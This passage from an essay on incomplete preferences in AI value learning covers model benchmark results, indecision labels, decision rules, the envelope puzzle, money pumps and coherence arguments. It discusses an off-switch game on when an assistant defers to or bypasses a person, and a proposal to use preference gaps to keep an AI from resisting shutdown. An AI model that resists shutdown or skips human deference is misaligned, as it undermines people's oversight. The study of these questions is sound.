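| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every chain of comparisons linking two items, but it also gave a definite answer on open questions, where no chain existed, usually by counting how many other items each one beat or lost to. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B made the opposite error. They tended to stop searching too early and call the items incomparable, so their high scores on open questions are poor evidence that they can recognise when the comparisons don't settle the order. Offering "not enough information" as an option corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on open questions but made it choose that option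 for most questions that a chain did settle.

These tests measure only whether the evidence settles a comparison. If no chain connects two items, the person may still have a preference they never stated, so the learner should record "unknown" and ask. A short conventional program can search for chains without error, and a designer could use one for this step regardless of which language model reads the text. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores may not apply to current systems.

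Language models may also be poor at predicting when people will be undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine older models dilemmas about which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often expressed indecision in such cases, but the models rarely did, even when they could choose a coin flip. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them express more indecision, though they still did not fully match the human pattern.

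### What answers should people be able to give?

A learner can recognise gaps in people's preferences more easily if people have a way to report them. The usual labels, such as those on the Chatbot Arena site, are coarse. In January 2026, Lee reported that the site's median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. A voter who found two answers equally good, one who could not weigh accuracy against brevity, and one who didn't understand the subject could all have voted for a tie.

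Other analyses report quite different tie rates. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports ties in 44% of Arena votes between versions of the same model and 35% of those between unrelated models. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% are ties and another 17.0% are "both are bad". Some of the variation may come from whether researchers count "both are bad" as a tie. They shouldn't, because one of two bad answers can still be better than the other.

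Tied votes are weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties depend more on how difficult or subjective the user's question is than on how close the chatbots' ratings are. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes 1% to 3% more accurate.

An experiment by McElfresh and colleagues shows why a learner cannot treat indecision as either a tie or missing data. They gave two groups of about sixty people the same fifteen dilemmas about which patient should get a kidney. One group could answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers. The other had to choose a patient, and 83% of its answers favoured the more popular one. Dropping the coin flips from the first group's answers gives a share of 89%, and splitting them equally between the patients gives 77%. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.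 The forced answers are not necessarily the true preferences, but the coin flips clearly were not just ties that people would otherwise have broken at random.

Flanigan and Si propose separate labels for indifference, when no reason for either option is strong, and conflict, when strong reasons favor different options. Suppose one job scores i points higher than another on income and f points higher on free time, where either number can be negative. If the person weighs income and free time equally, the total strength of the reasons is r = (|i| + |f|)/2 and the balance between them is κ = (i + f)/2. The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold. Otherwise, they are in conflict if |κ| < τ × r, where τ measures how lopsided the reasons must be before the person can decide.

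For A and B, r is 4 and κ is 0, so the person is in conflict. For A+ and A, both r and κ are 0.25, so the person prefers A+ unless the difference is too small to matter. With τ set to 0.2, the model reports conflict for exactly the pairs that a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves unranked. Under both methods, a job with more income is better only if it adds at least 1.5 points of income for each point of free time lost.

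Flanigan and Si then simulated learners that estimated how much a person cared about each of five features. In one setting, after 100 questions, the total error in the estimated weights, out of a possible 2, was 0.014 when people could report indecision and 0.16 when they had to choose. It was 0.34 when the learner discarded the indecisive answers. Separate labels for conflict and indifference made almost no difference to how fast the learner improved, so a single "I can't decide" button may be enough if the aim is only to estimate weights. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, so the gains would probably be smaller with real people.

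A learner that has to report gaps needs to know more about each refusal. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, and adds that relying on a few experts who can would be unrepresentative and undemocratic. Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. McElfresh and colleagues use Chang's term "parity" for differences too small to produce a preference, although Chang thinks that options can differ greatly and still be on a par. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure "completeness" by how reliably a model gives one of the offered answers, so a model would pass if it picked at random but fail if it replied that it could not rank the options.

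Experiments that let people decline to choose support part of Wang's doubt. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could tell a tie from not knowing, but most of those who answered "I don't know" gave a reason that fits having an undiscovered preference as well as it fits having no ranking. So people seem able to tell "equal" from "no answer", but there is much less evidence that they can tell whether two options are unranked or they just don't know the ranking yet.

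The learner could offer people four answers: "A is better", "B is better", "They are equally good" and "I can't say". If someone chooses the last, the learner could then ask "Is there anything you would need to know first?" and "Would a small raise in either job settle it?" These questions correspond to the tests above, and people can answer them without expert training.

The learner also has to keep the answers in which people decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, let the models answer "Equal" or "Depends", and "Depends" also covered cases they could not decide. It reported how often the models gave these answers but left both out when ranking their preferences. A learner that treated people's answers the same way could report how often someone declined to choose, but its ranking would not show for which pairs.

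## How should an agent act on a ranking with gaps?

An agent with one utility function can choose the option that scores highest. With a set of functions, it needs a further rule, because they may rank different options first. Suppose an assistant has to accept job A, B or D for the person in the example, whose weight on income can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Job | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 | Worst score | Largest regret |
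|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 0.55 |

A job's regret at a given weight is the gap between its score and the best score on the menu at that weight.

### Four rules, one menu

The most permissive rule lets the agent choose any maximal option, meaning one that is not ranked below any other available option. The person does not rank any of these three jobs above another, so all three are maximal.

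E-admissibility is stricter than maximality. An option is E-admissible if it comes first under at least one function in the set. B comes first at every weight below 0.5 and A at every weight above it. At 0.5, A and B tie, and D ranks below both. D is therefore maximal but not E-admissible, and nobody who settled on a weight within the range would choose it.

Two more cautious rules choose D. Maximin takes the job whose worst score is highest, and minimax regret takes the job whose largest regret is smallest.

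The cautious rules depend on how one function's scores compare with another's, which the person's preferences don't determine. Adding one point to every score in the w = 0.4 function leaves all the preferences unchanged, but it raises A's worst score to 6.0 and D's only to 5.5, so maximin switches to A. Minimax regret doesn't switch after that change, but it does switch to A if we triple the scores in the w = 0.6 function, which also leaves the preferences unchanged. Neither change affects the answers given by maximality and E-admissibility, because these rules never compare scores across functions.

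Minimax regret also violates path independence, which Benavoli and colleagues treat as a minimal requirement of rational choice. An agent that shortlists from part of a menu and then compares the shortlist with the rest should select the same options as an agent that sees the whole menu at once. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this requirement on finite menus. Minimax regret violates it if the menu gains a job with an income score of 11 and no free time, which scores 4.4 and 6.6. The assistant picks A when it compares all four jobs together, but if it first narrows the original three to D and then compares D with the new job, it picks the new job.

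### If the agent can toss a coin

As shown earlier, an even coin toss between A and B has expected scores of 5.4 and 5.6 and beats D at every weight. If the assistant may toss a coin, D is therefore no longer maximal, and the cautious rules no longer select it. Minimax regret selects the even toss, while maximin selects a lottery that gives A a 37.5% chance and scores 5.5 at every weight.

Evren proved a general version of this result. Suppose one lottery is strictly better than another exactly when every utility function in a compact, convex set gives it a higher expected utility. Then on any menu that includes all mixtures of its members, the maximal options are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some function in the set. On menus without lotteries, an option is E-admissible exactly when it would still be maximal if the agent could randomise.

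The proof resembles the one for the multi-utility theorem. If p is maximal, no lottery on the menu scores higher than p under every function. The changes in score from replacing p with another lottery form a convex set that never enters the region where every change is positive, so a hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane's coefficients give a weighted average of the functions, which p maximises. Evren calls the method scalarisation because it maximises one function at a time instead of comparing whole lists of scores.

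In Evren's illustration, an academic, Klaus, books a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both but not as well. If each specialist is worth 1 to the right kind of guest and 0 to the wrong kind, and the third restaurant is worth 0.4 to either kind, the third is maximal among the three. But tossing a coin between the specialists has an expected value of 0.5 for either kind of guest, which beats the third restaurant's 0.4.

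A better compromise, such as a job scoring 6 for income and 5.1 for free time, would survive. At a weight of 0.5 it gets 5.55, ahead of both A and B, and no lottery between them beats it. But it doesn't come first at either end weight, 0.4 or 0.6, so a designer who stores only the two end functions and checks which job comes first under each will wrongly exclude it. The two functions are enough to compare any pair of jobs, but a test for E-admissibility that matches Evren's result has to include the weights in between.

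Evren's definition of "strictly better" requires an option to score higher under every function. The person prefers the job at (7, 5) to B, but the two tie at a weight of 0.4, so the definition would not count the job at (7, 5) as strictly better. Leaving out the two end weights, as before, removes this disagreement for lotteries over a finite list of jobs.

The coin toss beats D even though the person will end up with A or B and prefers neither to D. This may seem odd, but *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends preferences of this kind with an example of two job offers. The plain offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery offer is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, would presumably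 prefer the plain offer, even if they couldn't rank it against either package in the mystery offer. Similarly, the toss between A and B has the same expected income as D and, on average, a quarter of a point more free time.

This defence assumes that the scores measure how the person feels about risk. Someone who dreads having little free time might reasonably keep D. An assistant should therefore see how the person chooses between some gambles before it replaces a compromise with a coin toss.

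### Take the sugar

The next puzzle comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010). In a version using the job offers, a recruiter tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets offer A and which gets offer B. The recruiter then adds a small raise, worth half a point of income, to the offer in the right-hand envelope. The person knows all this but not how the coin landed.

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
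|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B with the raise |
| Tails | B | A with the raise (A+) |

Everyone agrees that the person may take the right-hand envelope. The dispute is over whether rationality requires it.

Hare gives two arguments that the person must go right. First, the person knows of a reason to go right, the raise, and knows of no reason to go left. Second, the choice resembles an easier one, in which a single envelope holds A or B and the person is offered the raise on top of whatever is inside. Refusing that offer would be irrational. In both cases, one option gives an even chance of A or B, plus the raise, and the other gives the same chance without the raise. If those chances are all that matters, the person must go right.

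On the other side, the person can be certain that they would not prefer the right-hand offer if they opened both envelopes. On heads they would compare A with a slightly improved B, and on tails B with A+, and they rank neither pair. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, propose a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an action if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. Going left satisfies this. Refusing the raise in the single-envelope case does not, since the person would prefer to have the raise whichever job was inside. Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014. As Francis and Gustafsson report the argument, the point of choosing well among gambles is to get better final outcomes, and going right is certain not to lead to a better outcome than going left.

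Expected multi-utility theory requires choosing the right-hand envelope, whose expected score is 5.6 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.9 at 0.6, against 5.4 and 5.6 for the left-hand one. The independence axiom gives the same answer directly, because replacing A with A+ improves the lottery, and so does adding the raise to B. But the theory can't settle the dispute, because it describes a gamble only by the chances of each outcome. That description leaves out which outcomes occur together, and Competitiveness relies on that information.

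Bales and colleagues attack both of Hare's arguments. They test the first by imagining a charity that puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other. A coin toss again decides which voucher goes where, and the charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes on the left and the charity also adds a suit to each box. The recipient cares most about having a suit together with the casual voucher, and only the left-hand box can hold both. Counted separately, the chances of a suit and of each voucher are the same on both sides, and only the dollar differs, yet the recipient should choose the left-hand box. So we can't always list reasons item by item. The example doesn't affect the second argument, because the two boxes offer different chances of the complete outcomes.

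Against the second argument, Bales and colleagues replace the coin with a die, so that A goes into the right-hand envelope only if the die lands on six. Adding the raise to a single envelope is still obviously right, but Hare's theory now permits taking either envelope. They find this mismatch surprising, but it seems reasonable because the right-hand envelope now probably contains B and the left-hand one A, so the choice is close to the original hard one. They also think that Hare's theory requires taking the bonus only when the chances are exactly even. That is true if every coherent way of completing the preferences counts, including those on which A is vastly better than B. If the weights are limited to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the person must take the right-hand envelope whenever the chance that it contains A is between 31.25% and 62.5%.

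Francis and Gustafsson answer the argument from full information with a simpler gamble. One ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. The person knows they will prefer one of the tickets after the toss, but they should be indifferent beforehand. So people can't always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information, and a defender of Competitiveness has to explain why they may adopt the one this argument relies on.

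Their reply to Schoenfield is based on why the person cares about the outcomes. Suppose the options are a career as a lawyer, which pays more, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling, with an extra dollar for whichever career is in the right-hand envelope. Going left brings more fulfilment if the coin lands one way and less if it lands the other, and these differences cancel out. The differences in pay cancel out too, except for the extra dollar, which favours going right, so nothing the person cares about favours going left overall.

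Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, on which the person must choose an action that satisfies Competitiveness if some actions satisfy it and others don't. Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind leads to a cycle. Take three gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
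| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better result than the second in state 1, and their results are unranked in the other states, so the principle requires choosing the first over the second. For the same reason, it requires choosing the second over the third and the third over the first, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same jobs. The weaker principle avoids this objection because it only permits choices and doesn't require them.

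Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), also argues for comparing gambles by their chances of each outcome when some outcomes are unranked. The case for taking the bonus seems stronger overall, but this view still has to give up a plausible constraint. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

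An assistant can take the right-hand envelope without waiting for the dispute to be resolved, since both sides permit that choice. The dispute matters more when the learner is watching someone else choose. If Bales and colleagues are right, a person who takes the left-hand envelope has made no mistake, and the learner shouldn't conclude that the person places no value on money.

### When should the agent defer to a person?

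Tossing a coin between A and B may be rational, but many people would want to be asked. In the 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, which Wang discusses, Chang argues that current AI design "makes no room for hard choices". Some designs allow for uncertainty or for incomparable options, but Chang thinks hard choices differ from both and favours keeping a person involved in making them. This fits Chang's view that a person can choose between jobs that are on a par by committing to one. An assistant that accepts job A for someone has no better reason for the choice than they had, and it takes away their chance to commit.

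Benavoli and colleagues study whether an assistant would choose to defer, using a game based on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. The assistant can carry out a proposal x, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets x go ahead or switches the assistant off and keeps the status quo o. The assistant's only goal is to serve the person's utilities, which it learns from the person's honest reports of their choices.

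With several utilities, each action has a list of payoffs, one for each utility. An action is dominated if another action has a better list. Proposition 5 covers four cases. A "rational" person judges x and o without error, while a "bounded-rational" person has random noise added to each utility.

| | The assistant knows the utilities | The assistant is uncertain about them |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
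| Bounded-rational person | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

The top row holds because a rational person approves x if it is better than o and otherwise keeps o, so neither acting nor doing nothing can improve on asking them. The bottom left is the worrying case. Suppose the assistant knows that A+ is better than A, and the person wrongly rejects A+ 10% of the time. Deferring then has lower expected scores (5.18 and 6.27) than accepting A+ (5.2 and 6.3).

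For the remaining case, suppose x is either better than o by some amount on every utility or worse by the same amount, and the person judges which correctly 90% of the time. The assistant should defer unless it is more than 90% sure which is true.

The lemma about shifting weights implies that people appear to make errors when they have to choose between options they can't rank. An assistant that fits one utility function to those choices, and treats the result as certain, has nothing to gain by deferring. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility, a learner that kept only its best estimate never deferred, whereas learners that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Letting people report gaps removes the false appearance of error, which is why Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe assistants must allow for incomplete preferences.

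The researchers say the proposition applies when one action is strictly better than another. If x and o are unranked, all three of the assistant's actions are undominated, so the result permits deferring but doesn't require it. If B is the status quo and A is the proposal, the assistant could accept A without deferring and still be consistent with the proposition. For the same reason, the discouraging result about error-prone people doesn't extend to unranked options. If the person keeps B nine times in ten and otherwise approves A, deferring has expected scores of 5.72 and 5.28, and neither job beats both.

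The model also assumes that the person keeps the status quo whenever x is not better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon stated an earlier form of the proposition in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), but did not say what the person does when neither option is better. The added assumption is reasonable for an assistant that proposes changes to a settled life, but it gives little guidance to someone who has two job offers and no current job.

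Asking also takes time. In the single-utility version of the game, if each message carries a penalty and the assistant is certain of the person's utilities, deferring is never optimal, even when the person is rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in control shouldn't penalise an assistant for asking.

Wang replies that in some settings decisions come too fast or too often for an agent to ask people. The self-driving car is one example, and Wang thinks algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses probably are too.

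People can sometimes keep control in such settings by choosing the rule in advance. Wang describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel to reach a sicker patient. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded any that did worse than another rule on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once the policymakers have chosen a rule, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver without consulting anyone. The choice is still hard, but they make it only once and have time to think about it.

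### When is an arbitrary pick acceptable?

If nobody can be asked and nobody has set a rule, the agent can pick arbitrarily. Wang notes that randomising is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer than other methods, and finds it entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Tossing a coin would often seem inappropriate for a choice like that of Sartre's student. The options may be unranked in both cases, so the difference lies in the stakes and in whether the person has reason to make the decision themselves.

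Wang adds that a random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and what it does, which partly releases the agent from responsibility for the result. Most philosophers doubt that AI systems can be responsible for anything, as Wang acknowledges, but the people who deploy them can be. A company that lets its software choose someone's medical treatment at random should have to defend the decision to randomize.

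An arbitrary pick therefore seems acceptable when the agent has ruled out every option that is worse than another, and either little is at stake or waiting for an answer would do more harm than making a choice the person might not have made. A lot is at stake in choosing a career, so an arbitrary pick seems acceptable there only if an offer is about to expire and the person can't be reached. Even then, the assistant should prefer the option that is easiest to undo and tell the person that it picked arbitrarily.

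The learner should also leave such picks out of its data, since they are not evidence of a preference. But the agent needs to remember them, because a series of arbitrary choices, each acceptable alone, can take someone from A+ to B and then to A, which is worse than A+.

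## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

Because an agent with incomplete preferences may rank neither A+ against B nor B against A, it can swap job A+ for B and then B for A, and end up half a point of income worse off. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, since whoever makes the offers can keep the difference. Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Some AI safety researchers have argued on similar grounds that any sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximises a single utility function.

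### What the basic case shows

Suppose the agent knows both offers in advance. It can keep A+ or take B, and if it takes B, it can then keep B or take A. Its preferences don't require either swap. It loses nothing if it keeps A+, and if it stops at B, it has a job that is not worse than A+. In this case, incomplete preferences therefore permit a losing sequence of choices but don't force one. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each step would end up with A a quarter of the time. The trader can't count on a profit, because the agent may stop at B.

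The possible loss is still large. If the trader lowers only A's income, the pump stops once A's income score falls below about 6.67, because the agent then prefers B to A. But a trader who alternates between lowering A's income and B's free time in small steps could lead the agent almost to a job with B's income and A's free time (4, 3).

The risk of exploitation arises because gaps persist when options change slightly. Gustafsson points out that if every small change closed a gap, someone with gaps would be no easier to exploit than someone with ties. Relabelling A and B as "equal" doesn't help if the agent also treats A+ and B as equal. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the small-improvement argument and two variants in *Small amendment arguments*. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the underlying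 ranking is complete.

### Gustafsson's four offers

A cautious agent could avoid the basic pump by never giving up A+ for B. In Gustafsson's main argument, this caution makes the agent exploitable. In a version with the jobs, the agent starts with A+ and knows that a trader will make up to four offers. The trading ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
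|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (8, 3) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A with lower pay (7.5, 3) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B (4, 7) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B with less free time (4, 6.5) | Keeps A+ (8.5, 3) |

The agent works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, A+ and the worse version of B are unranked, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, accepting gives B for certain. Declining might lead to the worse version of B and can't lead to anything better than B, so a cautious agent accepts.
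- At offer 2, the choice is therefore between the worse version of A and B. These are unranked, so it might choose either.
- At offer 1, accepting gives A. Declining might lead to the worse version of A and can't lead to anything better than A, so a cautious agent accepts.

The agent ends up with A, although it could have kept A+ by declining every offer. This pump is "forcing" because caution requires the losing choice.

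Gustafsson needs ten premises to conclude that completeness is a requirement of rationality.

| Premise | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | If two options are unranked, some worse version of at least one of them is still unranked against the other |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If this is true of one of the options, it is true of the other |
| Backward induction | A rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account |
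| Decision-Tree Separability | Only options that the agent can still reach affect what is rational now |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Knowingly passing up an option and then choosing a worse version of it is irrational |
| Rational Decomposition | If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later |
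| Unexploitability | Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational |
| Possibility | Someone could face the four offers |
| Preferential Invulnerability | If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are always irrational |

Caution follows from four of these premises. In the basic case, swapping A+ for B and then B for A is irrational, so at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. The second isn't, since A+ is no longer available by then and A is not worse than B. So the first swap is irrational. Whether a swap is rational can't depend on what happens later, so the first swap is irrational even for an agent that will keep B.

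That last step is hard to accept, because an agent that is certain to keep B has nothing to guard against, and B is not worse than A+. Gustafsson answers that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's predictions, so it applies even when the agent is certain. This is true, but it is also a reason to suspect one of the premises.

The assumption most likely to be at fault is Decision-Tree Separability, which *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also singles out. Gustafsson concedes that the argument fails if rationality requires an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to abandon it, but he denies that rationality requires this. Suppose an agent that planned to keep A+ reaches offer 4. It never preferred A+ to the worse version of B, and it can no longer get the B it passed up, so Gustafsson thinks abandoning the plan would not be irrational.

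He may be right, but an agent can avoid the loss by sticking to its plan whether or not rationality requires it to. In *Disorderly Preferences*, Andreou (2023) also disputes the usual conclusion drawn from money pumps. She reinterprets the argument against cyclic preferences and defends incomplete preferences in a similar way.

### From money pumps to predictions about AI

In the 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed modeling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which any member can veto a trade. In the job example, one member can give income a weight of 0.4 and another a weight of 0.6. If the committee holds A+, the 0.6 member vetoes a swap for B. If it holds B, the 0.4 member vetoes a swap for either A or A+. The committee therefore never enters the basic pump, and if it starts with A+ or B, it keeps that job.

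This challenged what AI safety researchers call coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. On this view, capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, so they will act like expected-utility maximisers.

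In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) found that none of the theorems researchers had cited for the first step establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness.

That leaves money pumps, and completeness matters doubly there, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

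### Refusing anything worse than an option already passed up

Thornley replies to the money pump for completeness with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, the agent must refuse A, but it may still move to a job that is not worse than A+, such as a version of A with an income score of 9. The policy is less restrictive than the committee's veto, which would have kept the agent in A+.

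Thornley shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy required the agent to choose z over y even though it prefers y. The policy forbids y only if the agent passed up some x that it prefers to y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers x to z. Every available option is then worse than x, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken x.

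The policy also protects the agent from exploitation through the four offers. An agent that has declined B at offer 3 will refuse the worse version of B at offer 4, so declining offer 3 now leads to A+ for certain. Similarly, an agent that has declined A at offer 1 will refuse the worse version of A at offer 2. At offer 1, the agent can therefore predict that declining leads to A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the same cautious reasoning that previously led the agent to accept A now leads it to decline.

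Gustafsson could correctly reply that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability. But Thornley is asking whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. If a designer can build an agent that reliably remembers the options it has turned down, the agent is safe from these money pumps, even if forgetting would not be irrational.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent chooses among plans that specify what to do in every situation it might reach. When preferences are transitive, the rule allows a plan if no plan available now or earlier is better. For the four offers, this leaves only plans that end with A+ or B.

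Petersen distinguishes losses that preferences force on an agent from losses they merely permit. When the agent knows its options, ordinary consistency rules out forced losses, even if the agent never looks ahead. Dynamic Strong Maximality also rules out the permitted ones. This holds whether the agent replans at every step, predicts its later choices or commits to a plan at the start. It also holds when chance affects what the agent will face, although for an agent that replans, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

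### Would the committee gain from a deal?

An agent that avoids exploitation can still miss out on gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of a veto committee would do better by agreeing on some trades in advance, and that such deals make the committee's preferences more complete.

Suppose the committee will hold B if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails. A trader will then offer A+ in exchange for B on heads, or B in exchange for A on tails. The 0.4 member would veto the swap on heads, and the 0.6 member would veto the one on tails. Before the toss, though, the committee can compare four plans.

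| Plan | Job on heads | Job on tails | Expected score at w = 0.4 | Expected score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | B | A | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Accept both swaps | A+ | B | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Accept only on heads | A+ | A | 5.1 | 6.15 |
| Accept only on tails | B | B | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Both members prefer accepting both swaps to refusing both, so each should agree to give up its veto if the other does too. The committee then acts as if it ranked A+ above B and B above A, just as a person with a weight of 0.48 would.

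The other two plans also each fit a range of weights. Someone with a weight above 0.5 would accept only on heads, and someone with a weight below 0.47 would accept only on tails. No weight fits refusing both, since that would mean choosing B over A+ and A over B. In this example, refusing both is the only plan that is worse than another, and the only one that no complete ranking could produce.

By Evren's theorem from the previous section, if the agent can also randomise among its plans, every plan that no other plan beats has the highest expected score at some weight in the range. An agent that always picks such a plan will therefore act, across all the offers it foresees, as if it had one utility function.

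The deal has the same structure as Hare's envelope puzzle, so whether an agent must accept it depends on how the agent should treat gambles. Expected multi-utility theory requires the agent to accept, while Competitiveness permits it to refuse. As in the puzzle, the case for accepting seems stronger.

Petersen objects that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not a group of negotiators. Wentworth replied that if a committee would make such a deal, a single agent would commit itself to acting the same way, although he had not worked through the mathematics. The job example supports Wentworth, because the calculation uses two sets of scores and would be the same if one person were torn between them. But the example doesn't show that Petersen's agent would miss out on anything, because Dynamic Strong Maximality compares whole plans and so already excludes refusing both swaps.

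### Do past choices complete the preferences?

If an agent avoids every dominated plan by acting as if it had settled on a weight, its preferences might be effectively complete. Petersen calls this the "trammelling" concern and answers it by distinguishing what an agent chooses from what it had to choose. In the coin example, the agent may pick any of three plans out of four. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay to water.

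Wentworth was not persuaded, because he thought the argument merely moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, when it picks a plan, and that afterwards the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. This mattered to him because Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it from caring whether people shut it down.

Wentworth is right about how the agent behaves once it has a plan, but the gap still matters before then. Someone could ask the agent to accept only the swap on heads, and it would have no reason to resist. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.48 would have a reason to resist, since it prefers to accept both swaps.

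Unexpected offers can also make the agent act as if it ranked options that it doesn't rank. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B, expecting no further offers, and a trader then offers A. The agent must refuse, because taking A would leave it worse off than if it had kept A+. An observer who missed the earlier trade would conclude that the agent prefers B to A, although it ranks neither above the other. The more good options the agent has passed up, the more often it will have to refuse offers in this way.

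Petersen proves some limits on this effect for cases without chance events. If a surprise only gives the agent new ways to reach options it already knew about, the rule never adds a preference between the options that were allowed at the start. If new options appear, the agent can still choose freely among unranked options as long as no other option is better than any of them.

A stronger result guarantees at least one such option for each "comparability class", but only if the options divide into classes where every pair within a class is ranked and no pair across classes is. The jobs don't divide this way, because the job at (7.5, 6) is ranked against both A and B, which are unranked against each other. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't cover ordinary trade-offs between income and free time.

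Even so, the policy by itself constrains the agent little. Passing up A+ rules out only the jobs that are worse than A+, and leaves the agent free to choose between B and any better version of A. Chance offers like the coin example constrain it much more, because an agent that foresees many of them has to act on a consistent weight across all of them. Surprises can also leave an agent with only options worse than one it passed up. Petersen attributes such losses to ignorance of what was coming, which can hurt an agent with complete preferences just as badly.

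The policy can also be described without any gaps. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on an agent's whole history of actions and situations, not only on what it ends up owning. An agent that refuses A after passing up A+ could then have complete preferences, in which "A after passing up A+" ranks below B. Gustafsson considers preferences like this irrational, because they depend on an option that is no longer available. But an agent with these preferences would make the same trades as one that has a gap and follows Thornley's policy, so we can't tell from its trades alone which description is correct.

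### The agent's preferences and its model of a person

Even if an AI system's own preferences must be complete, its model of a person's values need not be. For example, an assistant whose only goal is to report people's preferences accurately can rank its possible reports by how likely they are to be correct. Its own preferences over reports are then complete, but its best report about jobs A and B may still be that the person doesn't rank them.

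Gustafsson's argument is about rational preferences in general, so if it is sound, it applies to the person too. It would show that the person ought to have some ranking of A and B, but not which one. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 protect them equally well from money pumps but rank the jobs in opposite orders. A learner that picked one of these weights would attribute to the person a preference they don't have.

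People who follow Thornley's policy can also mislead a learner. If someone gives up A+ for B and then refuses A, the refusal is poor evidence that they think B is better than A. To interpret the refusal, the learner has to know what the person turned down earlier.

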